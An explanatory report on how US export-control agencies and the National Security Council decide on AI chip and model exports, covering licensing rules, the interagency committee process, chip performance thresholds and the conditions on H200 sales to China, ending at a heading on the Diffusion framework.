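# How export-control committees and national security councils decide on AI chips and frontier models

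## What is controlled, and who takes part in the decision

Export-control committees and national security councils decide, mostly in private, where advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips may go and, increasingly, who may use the most capable AI models, called frontier models. An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. In the United States that permission is a license, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licenses for civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Other countries have similar systems, but the American one matters most for AI because it applies to chips that never pass through the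 United States.

### Why governments reach for chips

Chips are among the few things a government can physically withhold to hold back another country's AI work. Papers circulate, researchers change jobs, and a trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are enough to run it and easy to copy. Chips also come from very few places. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

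AI developers also need chips in very large numbers. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of a January 2025 rule by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, refers to the "large clusters" of chips necessary to train the most advanced models. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) cites a House committee's findings that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to firms with Chinese ties. These were Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and a comparable AMD chip. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, though approval does not mean the chips have been sold. Orders of that size leave invoices and freight records that a licensing system can use.

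A known weakness of chip controls is that they give the target country a strong reason to build up its own suppliers. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by four analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Beijing moved funding to local software companies when the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in 2025. Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, but China's sense of urgency remained. Chip controls may therefore only delay the target country, and the length of the delay depends partly on whether it can get the machines to make its own chips.

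### Machines, weights and rented computing

That is partly why the controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added several kinds of machine to its list, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The bureau's stated aim was to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

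The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the control list in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The entry covered only certain advanced "closed" weights, meaning those that a developer keeps to itself. (US export rules generally do not apply to software or technology that its owner has made public.) Four months later, a new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

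Remote use is harder to control because a Chinese company that rents computing time in a Malaysian data center never receives a chip, so there is no shipment to the company for a licensing officer to stop. The same November 2026 rule therefore applies the license requirement to the chips that go into the data center. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license if it knows that the chips will serve a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The cutoff works out to roughly 570 chips at the top of the H200's speed class. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so an operator that installs chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese tenant may need a license even though the chips have not moved.

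### From a chip to a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR on what the rules cover, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item covered by US rules from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, and it can need a license too. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as an export to that person's country and can also need a license.

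The foreign direct product rule brings a chip made in Taiwan under US rules if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Leading chip plants all depend on American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. The version for these chips applies whatever the destination. BIS has taken the same approach to chipmaking machines. According to CSIS, the bureau asserted authority over ASML's Dutch equipment until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

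Whether a sale that falls under US rules needs a license depends on the item, where it is going and who will get it. Much depends on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way, though it is not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list, but State Department decisions also affect what is on it. When the State Department took Cambodia off its own list of restricted arms destinations in November 2025, BIS removed the country from D:5 and described this as a conforming change.

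Whether advanced chips need a license depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are based, as well as on the shipping address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a requirement dating from November 2023 that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a license for these chips wherever it is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs one.

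Once a sale needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, provided the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders. The bureau expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since a presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying.

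Under the January 2026 rule, the outcome can also depend on whether a sale is defined as an export or a reexport. Only exports *from the United States* are eligible for case-by-case review. An H200 sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai is a reexport and still faces a presumption of denial. If the seller first brings the same chip to the United States, has an independent laboratory test a sample of the batch, and then ships it to the same buyer, the presumption no longer applies. Sales to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia face the presumption of denial by either route.

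### The participants

Commerce comes first because it holds the legal powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the only agency that can determine whether an item falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and what license it needs. The BIS mission statement lists "economic objectives" alongside national security and foreign policy, and also includes promoting American technological leadership. BIS will therefore often have reasonable arguments both for approving a sale and for stopping it.

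Three other departments, Defense, State and Energy, may review any license application. (The regulations still list a fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which merged into State in 1999.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter on how applications are processed, sets out each department's concerns. Defense is concerned mainly with national security and regional stability. State shares those concerns and has several more, including missile technology, terrorism and sanctions. Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation. Because the review policy for AI chips is in the part of the EAR on regional stability, Defense and State have a clear formal interest in a large chip sale, and Energy has a weaker one.

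Defense has a reputation for leaning toward refusal, Commerce for leaning toward approval, and State for weighing how either decision would affect foreign relations. These are tendencies at best, and a new secretary can change them.

Treasury has no standing right to review licenses under these rules, though BIS may refer an application to it. It usually acts through financial sanctions, which it runs under separate laws. But in November 2026 it took a leading part in chip policy, with a position that was only partly hawkish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted tighter limits on a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. After the rule on remote access came out, he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restriction.

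The intelligence agencies supply facts, mainly about who a buyer really is and whom it works for. BIS must consider any available intelligence when it reviews an application, but the regulations don't give the agencies that collected it a vote. These agencies usually want to protect their sources, which can limit what applicants learn. When BIS notifies an applicant that it intends to refuse a license, it gives the specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy allow.

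The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for coordinating security policy. Its staff work in the White House and do not issue licenses or sign export rules. They generally want a single position that the departments will carry out and the president will support, and they run the committees meant to produce one. The president can direct policy from the start and can also settle a license dispute as a last resort, after the departments have taken it up through several levels of committee.

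### Authority and influence

To see who matters in a decision, it helps to ask who can start it, block it, sign it, and reverse it. For an ordinary license, the exporter starts the process by applying, and a reviewing department can object and force it up to more senior officials. BIS signs the license and can later revoke all or part of it without notice. These roles differ for other decisions, and the power to sign may belong to lower-ranking officials than an outsider would guess. For example, two BIS officials below the rank of assistant secretary can each inform a company, orally at first if need be, that a product made abroad falls under US rules and needs a license.

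Practice can depart from these rules. Suppose a mid-level official on the NSC staff dislikes a large chip sale to a Gulf state. She cannot refuse the license, but she draws up the agenda for the meeting where the departments would settle their differences over it, and she leaves the sale off it for two months. Commerce officials prefer not to approve the license before the White House has taken a position, so they wait, and the buyer goes elsewhere. Because nobody refused the license, the exporter has no decision to appeal.

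*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored adding Megaspeed to an export-control list. He said on November 13, 2026 that this had not happened because Commerce "has the pen." If his account is right, four agencies agreed on the listing but could not get Commerce, which had the power to sign it, to act.

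On November 15, BIS released its rule on remote access. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, so Commerce issued the rule but apparently did not write it.

Both statements come from parties to a quarrel. Bessent had a reason to blame Commerce for the delay, and BIS, under criticism over Nvidia, may have had its own reasons for saying so pointedly who wrote the rule. But neither side disputed that BIS held the legal power. The rule took effect on November 19 as a BIS regulation. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and will issue or refuse the licenses the rule requires.

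## How the US National Security Council sets the policy

The National Security Council (NSC) can help write a chip rule, as BIS says it did in November 2026, but only Commerce can issue one. Congress created the council in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on how to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy, and gave it no power to issue regulations or licenses or to list companies. The council matters because the departments work for the president, and they usually use its meetings to argue over what he should do and to hear what he has decided.

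"The NSC" can mean the president and the cabinet members who form the council, or the White House staff who serve them. When reporters write that the NSC is pushing for something, they usually mean the staff.

### How a paper reaches the president

New presidents usually set out the council's structure in a memorandum soon after taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). President Trump signed the current version, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), on January 20, 2025. It revoked President Biden's version but kept the usual layers of committees under the council.

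Most of the work happens in the policy coordination committees, the lowest level of the system. A member of the NSC staff chairs each one, and the departments generally send assistant secretaries. Under Biden these groups were called interagency policy committees. If the proposal is to restrict a new kind of memory chip, for example, the chair circulates a paper with several options and asks for comments. Commerce might estimate what American firms would lose, State might warn how South Korea would react, and the intelligence agencies might judge how soon Chinese firms could make the chip themselves. If the details get too technical, the chair can set up a working group to debate questions such as how fast a chip must be for the restriction to apply.

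The paper then goes to the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments meet under the principal deputy national security adviser. They check that the work is ready for their bosses and can settle some questions themselves. The remaining questions go to the Principals Committee, where the cabinet members meet without the president and the national security adviser chairs.

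The Principals Committee can settle a matter only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. One formal objection sends the matter to the full council, which the president chairs. Members also vote separately on whether the president needs to see the question, and a single dissent in that vote also sends it up. A cabinet secretary who dislikes a proposal therefore can't block it at this level, but can force the president to deal with it.

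The national security adviser has more scope to block proposals, because he sets the agenda and decides who attends. Any voting member may propose an item, but the adviser chooses whether to include it. Consensus also requires agreement only from those present, so a department that isn't invited can't object.

The Secretary of Commerce, whose department signs the chip export rules, is not a member of the council. The Secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense, Energy and the Interior are members, as is the Attorney General. Commerce's deputy secretary is not a regular member of the Deputies Committee either. The adviser can invite any senior official, and a meeting on chip controls without Commerce would be strange, but Commerce attends only by invitation.

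At the end of the process, the president may sign a national security presidential memorandum, which sets a policy and the steps agencies must take, often with deadlines. Many decisions appear only in the record of the meeting, which the NSC's executive secretary sends out with a list of who has to do what. Agencies act on that record, so its wording can be worth disputing. A member who thinks it is wrong has three business days to object in writing, and the last appeal goes to the White House chief of staff. A president can reverse any of these decisions with a new instruction, though a rule that Commerce has already issued generally stays in force until Commerce changes it.

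### The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The idea came from people who had worked it out before they joined the government. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China, who interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, traced it largely to two institutions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended chip controls on China in 2021. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan had written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking machines.

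By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny, who had run the think tank, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They took posts on the NSC staff and in the White House science office. They also inherited the foreign direct product rule, a legal tool the first Trump administration had used in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

The group had instructions to start on chipmaking equipment even before Biden took office, and later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the plan who got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed him. Biden wanted narrow controls and told his staff to "use a scalpel." He had approved them by early 2022, more than six months before they became public.

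Much of the delay came from talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that Chinese chip plants could buy in place of American ones. Meanwhile, Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip at the time, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China held military exercises in which it fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the exercises made the case for speed clearer. Also in August, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need export licenses for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

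Sullivan argued publicly on September 16 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Under the earlier aim, Washington could let China buy better chips each time American ones improved, but seeking the largest possible lead means the limit should stay where it is as American chips improve. Sullivan's formula leaves open where to set that limit and when a further restriction would do more harm than good. It is also hard to reconcile with Biden's scalpel approach, and officials were soon arguing over this.

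In 2023, Commerce was revising its export controls to cover the A800, a chip Nvidia had modified for China in response to them. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, Commerce, then led by Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other three agencies and the White House refused. Commerce then issued a rule that banned the A800. In the 2026 dispute over Megaspeed, Commerce again disagreed with the other departments and, by Treasury Secretary Bessent's account, held out for months. Commerce had the same legal powers both times. One plausible difference is that in 2023 the White House had an effective way of telling Commerce to use them. However, the account of each dispute comes from only one side.

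The allies had much less say over the timing than the American departments did. When the talks dragged on, the White House went ahead without them. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, called this "a down payment" that would show the United States had "skin in the game." Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to impose their own controls, though looser ones than Washington wanted. Acting alone seems to have sped up the talks. It also meant American toolmakers lost Chinese sales while their foreign competitors could keep selling, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained loudly. Sullivan spoke to the heads of many companies himself after the announcement.

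### The October 2024 memorandum on AI

Two years later, Biden used the NSC's most formal instrument for AI models. His national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 assigned dozens of tasks, most due within a few months. Commerce's AI Safety Institute became the main government contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The National Security Agency was to develop a way to test models quickly and in secret for their usefulness in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The intelligence agencies had to identify where a foreign government could disrupt the AI supply chain. A companion document limited the government's own use of AI, including a ban on removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

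The memorandum could bind agencies but not companies, so testing of private models was voluntary. It also left the technical limits for chip exports to the Commerce Department.

Biden's AI memorandum did not lapse when he left office. Trump's January 2025 memorandum on the NSC replaced earlier directives only where they conflicted with its rules on how the council works. But Trump also revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the AI memorandum, and told his national security, AI and science advisers to review everything done under that order. The AI Safety Institute's testing role survived this review. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the companies' contact for voluntary tests. Outsiders have a much harder time tracking what happened to the classified work.

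### The council since 2025

Trump's memorandum kept the council's formal structure similar to the one under Biden, but the staff changed more. Trump removed many staff members when he returned to office, and in April 2025 he fired David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. He had appointed Feith only months before. The White House later closed Feith's directorate, which had led the work on chip controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team for supply-chain security. CNN reported that the White House put more than 100 NSC staff on leave on May 23.

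By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also acting national security adviser, having taken over from Mike Waltz on May 1. Only Henry Kissinger had held both jobs at once before, from 1973 to 1975. Citing Fox News, Martinez (2026) reported in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* that Trump made the arrangement permanent in September 2026. Former NSC officials regard each post as a full-time job. The roles also conflict, because the memorandum requires the adviser to report the departments' differences to the president accurately, and Rubio runs one of those departments.

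Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026), a Reuters report, found that most National Security Council staff had played no part in key decisions since Rubio took over. Chip and AI policy moved to other parts of the White House and a few cabinet members. A former State Department official told The Wire China that in 2025 it rested largely with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's chief AI adviser, informally called his "AI czar." Sacks, Rubio and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed the introduction to the administration's July 2025 AI plan.

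Sacks left in the spring of 2026 for an advisory role outside the government, according to *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). By then, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was leading the White House's work on AI. She coordinated the departments that dealt with it for about eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler." She then left, and Trump replaced her with her deputy, Stephen Miller, days after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Parry (2026) reported in *Trump admin officials most likely to exit after devastating GOP defeat*.

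Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left less than two weeks later. His office coordinates cybersecurity policy and had a part in the administration's executive order on AI. Officials gave reporters conflicting accounts of whether he resigned or Miller pushed him out, according to *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026). A permanent successor will need approval from the Senate, which Democrats will control from January.

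In early December 2026 the main posts stood as follows.

| Post | Holder | Since | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio, also Secretary of State | May 2025 (acting until September 2026) | Mike Waltz |
| White House chief of staff | Stephen Miller | November 9, 2026 | Susie Wiles |
| AI czar | Jay Clayton, also director of national intelligence | October 2026 | David Sacks |
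| National cyber director | Kirsten Davies (acting), the Pentagon's chief information officer | November 2026 | Sean Cairncross |

Jay Clayton is both the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, and he leads a group called the "Super Intelligence Force." NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump's description of the group, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The description doesn't mention exports. Under the 2025 memorandum, the director of national intelligence attends the council without a vote. Unless the president has changed that, Clayton can advise the council on chip policy but can't formally object to it.

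The NSC may be regaining some influence. At the end of May 2026 Mike Needham, one of Rubio's closest aides at State, became a deputy national security adviser, and Reuters reported that other Rubio allies were moving into senior posts. If BIS described the November remote-access rule correctly, the council was again shaping chip controls by then. But the staff kept changing. By August another deputy adviser, Andy Baker, was leaving, Slattery (2026) reported in *White House national security official to depart administration*.

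### Central coordination and the expert agencies

The main argument for a strong NSC is that no single department is responsible for the whole problem. Defense, for example, doesn't have to handle the Dutch trade minister's objections. Someone has to make the departments argue from the same facts and then hold them to the result. The 2022 controls needed four departments and a novel use of the law, and Commerce probably would not have attempted them alone. A former Commerce official credited the White House team, saying they "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

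Critics answer that the people who know most about a subject work in the departments. Reuters reported that some State Department and Pentagon officials complained privately about how central the NSC's role was under Biden. For chips, the concern is partly practical. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, called deciding what to control "a fraught process" that needed constant updating. A White House staffer can demand a stricter rule, but engineers and licensing officers have to work out which chips it covers and what manufacturers will design next. The A800 got past the first version of the chip controls within months, even though the White House had been closely involved.

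A strong process does not guarantee a lasting policy either. Biden's officials rushed out the January 2025 diffusion framework, which covered AI chips worldwide as well as model weights, and it lasted only a short time after Biden left office. Nvidia attacked the framework as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret," but the company had billions of dollars at stake, so its view of the process should be discounted somewhat.

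Centralization took a different form in 2025, as power moved toward the White House while the committees that would have brought in the departments grew weaker. The Wire China reported that BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who handled export policy and licenses, and that its head had limited access to Lutnick. The State Department closed its own office for emerging technology that July, and a spokesperson said the reorganization had "streamlined decision-making" without harming core functions. A small circle can move faster, but one former official compared the changes to trying "to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." That complaint is more serious than the Biden-era one, because experts whom the NSC overrules have at least had a chance to point out a mistake.

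Outsiders seldom see the minutes, so they have to judge the process by what becomes public. It is a bad sign when a rule surprises the agency responsible for it. According to The Wire China, the administration drafted its short-lived 2025 controls on chip-design software without BIS staff. An agency that learns of a policy from the press can't warn of its flaws beforehand and has to work out the details afterward. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from certain chip sales to China. Weeks later, officials still had not put the arrangement into a rule, though BIS had begun approving licenses.

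Senior officials may also contradict each other on basic facts, which suggests that nobody has circulated a common paper. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later Sacks criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Both statements could be true, but they support opposite policies. A working committee would ask for an agreed intelligence estimate as one of its first steps.

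Sometimes the council never seems to meet on a dispute. Treasury Secretary Bessent has a seat on the council and could have proposed Megaspeed for discussion at any time during the months of deadlock. Under the consensus rule, one formal objection would then have put the question before the president. Bessent ended up making his case to reporters. Perhaps he never asked for a discussion, or Rubio left it off the agenda, or the principals met and Commerce ignored the result.

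## How a chip rule is written and issued

The National Security Council can record a decision to restrict a chip, but companies can keep shipping it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the decision into a regulation or a letter. Drafting that document includes choosing how fast a chip must be before it needs a license and what an applicant must prove to get one.

### From a decision to a regulation

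The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes the first draft. Its regulatory staff handle the legal text, and engineers in its technical divisions work out which products a limit would cover. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires Commerce to consult Defense, State and Energy about what to control, but not to get their consent. A department that dislikes a draft sends comments, and if BIS won't change the text, the department can take the dispute to the committees of the National Security Council (NSC). This can be slow. The AI Diffusion framework, which BIS issued in January 2025, described a year of study with the three departments and the intelligence agencies.

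The draft then goes to the White House budget office. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires agencies to send that office their "significant" rules before publishing them. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of non-defense goods such as chips. The budget office has up to 90 days and often takes far less. It circulates the draft to other agencies again, so a department that lost the argument with BIS can raise its objections again, and agencies that BIS never consulted may see the draft for the first time. The office can return a draft to BIS or hold on to it. If the two can't agree, the president decides.

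An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then signs the rule and sends it to the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, which usually puts the text on public display shortly before printing it. These last steps can go quickly. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. BIS's rule on those sales, signed by deputy assistant secretary Julia Khersonsky, has a docket number dated January 12, 2026. The Federal Register received the text the next afternoon, and the rule took effect when it was published on January 15. To reverse such a rule, BIS has to issue another one, unless Congress steps in.

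BIS announced the November 2026 rule on remote access on Sunday, November 15, put it on public display the next day and published it on November 19, so accounts of the rule give different dates. Only the publication date has legal effect. BIS said that Treasury and the NSC had written the text, but the two contacts listed in the rule run BIS's own regulatory and AI divisions.

### Skipping public comment

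The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, collect public comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from these requirements and from the 1946 act's provisions on court review. BIS can therefore publish a rule that nobody outside the government has seen and enforce it that day. It can also skip the usual analysis of how a rule would affect small businesses, because agencies must do that analysis only when they have to take comments.

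The usual justification for skipping public comment is that a comment period would give buyers time to stockpile. If BIS proposed a ban on a chip and spent six months reading comments, Chinese buyers would spend those months ordering as many as Nvidia could make. This is a strong argument for issuing a new restriction without notice, but a weak one for a rule that loosens controls, as the January 2026 rule did, because nobody needs to hoard a chip that is about to become easier to buy. Section 1762 lets BIS skip public comment for both kinds of rule.

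Plans for a rule don't always stay secret, either. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan for the remote-access rule months before BIS issued it, and said the administration might share it with industry as early as September. If it did, some companies could comment on the plan when the public could not.

Skipping comments also lets mistakes through. BIS expected the January 2026 rule to bring 100 extra license applications a year, and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. In that time an applicant would have to document its American sales, its suppliers' factory capacity and its customer's security, among other things. Any exporter could have told BIS that the figure was far too low. The estimate itself is harmless, but loose wording elsewhere in the same rule could affect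 how many chips China can buy.

When BIS wants comments, it usually issues an interim final rule and takes the comments afterward. An interim final rule binds companies from its effective date, like any other rule. BIS then reads the comments and may revise the text, but it has no deadline for doing so, and one interim rule often replaces another. BIS used this form for the October 2022 chip controls, their revision a year later, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Diffusion framework, and the November 2026 rule. It issued the January 2026 rule as a final rule, with no comment period.

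### Letters to single companies

Even a rule issued without public comment takes weeks to draft and clear. When BIS needs to act faster, it can write to a company directly. Several sections of the EAR let it "inform" an exporter that a particular item, buyer or use now requires a license, for example because of the risk that the item will end up in a Chinese military supercomputer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement binds the company as soon as it gets the notice. If an official gives the notice orally, BIS must follow up in writing within two working days.

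The private notice Nvidia received in August 2022 was of this kind, and it came about six weeks before BIS published the October controls. AMD got a similar notice about one of its chips. BIS can also use a notice to make a published rule take effect early. In October 2023 it released its revised chip controls with a 30-day delay, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its best chips immediately. The 2025 restriction on chip-design software also came by letter.

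Letters are fast partly because they skip budget office review and publication in the Federal Register. They bind only the companies that receive them, so one firm may have to stop selling a product that a competitor can still sell. BIS can send and withdraw letters without announcing them, and the public usually learns of one when a company has to disclose it to outside shareholders.

Sometimes Commerce restricts one company by letter and later issues a general rule that covers others too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Commerce had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip manufacturers in general new duties to check whom they were making such chips for.

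### Measuring a chip's speed

The chip rules rely mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length accounts for the extra work that longer numbers take. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score, 16,000, as one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

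The formal definition starts from "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count both, so anyone working from a data sheet can leave out the 2.

Nvidia's figures for the H200 work out to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The data sheet lists twice that speed, 1,979 trillion, a figure that applies only when the chip can save work by skipping zeros in the data. The regulations count the speed without that shortcut. Someone who used the higher number would get a TPP of about 31,700 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was far over the January 2026 limit of 21,000.

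TPP leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. The January 2026 rule therefore sets a second limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on how fast data can move between the chip and its memory. The following comparison uses the makers' published figures, with the B200 representing Nvidia's newer Blackwell line.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
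|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |
| *January 2026 limit* | | *below 21,000* | *below 6,500* |

The H200 is about a quarter below each limit, but AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below the limit on TPP. BIS named both chips in the rule as examples of what it meant to cover, and a TPP limit of 16,000 would have admitted the H200 but not the MI325X. Officials probably decided to admit a recent product from each of the two big American makers, then took the faster chip's TPP and rounded it up to the next thousand. If so, the limit of 21,000 reflects what AMD had on sale and is little guide to how fast a chip must be to be dangerous in Chinese hands. BIS didn't offer a military estimate in the rule, though one could in principle have produced the same number.

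BIS has set thresholds to fit particular products before. The October 2022 controls covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400 in the A800, kept the processor's speed the same, and sold the chip in China until BIS dropped the data-rate test a year later. The January 2026 limits are harder to get around because a chip has to be below both of them, so a B200 with slower memory still wouldn't qualify.

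### The conditions on H200 sales

A chip below both limits still needs a license, and the application still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter makes nine certifications. To protect American customers, the exporter must certify that the Chinese order won't delay their orders for any of its advanced chips, including models that China can't buy. It must also certify that the order won't divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, the second promise is hard to make, because TSMC produces the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and a wafer used for one could arguably have been used for the other.

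Other requirements concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the remote users it expects from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be nearly all its customers. Such a company needs BIS's permission to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. BIS reserves the right to check these statements by any method it chooses, but much of the information comes from the buyer, and American officials can't easily inspect a data center in China.

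The independent laboratory that tests the chips must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another. This gives BIS a quick way to hold up applications without changing the rule.

The condition with the clearest effect on volume is that a maker's exports to China and Macau can't exceed half of its American sales of the same product. Suppose a company has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers for use in the United States. At 15,800 TPP each, they total 15.8 billion TPP. Half of that is 7.9 billion, enough for 500,000 H200s. If the company has already sent 300,000 to China, it can send 200,000 more, and each additional 100,000 sold for use in the United States adds 50,000 to the allowance. Chips that an American cloud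 company installs in Malaysia don't count toward the American total.

BIS states this cap as a number of chips in the rule's introduction, but as an amount of TPP in the binding text. The two measures give the same result as long as the chips are identical. If the maker sent China a version that ran at half speed, a cap on chips would still allow only 500,000, while a cap on TPP would allow 1 million. BIS would then have to decide whether the slower version was the same product.

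The cap also seems to exclude chips designed only for China, such as a new A800, since half of zero American sales is zero. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but BIS left that condition out of the binding text.

If the cap applies to all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, Nvidia and AMD together need about 1.76 million US sales before they can ship them all. Shipping the full 3.4 million chips in their applications would require 6.8 million US sales. Because ECRA keeps license applications confidential, outsiders generally can't check whether a company is within its limit.

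### The Diffusion framework

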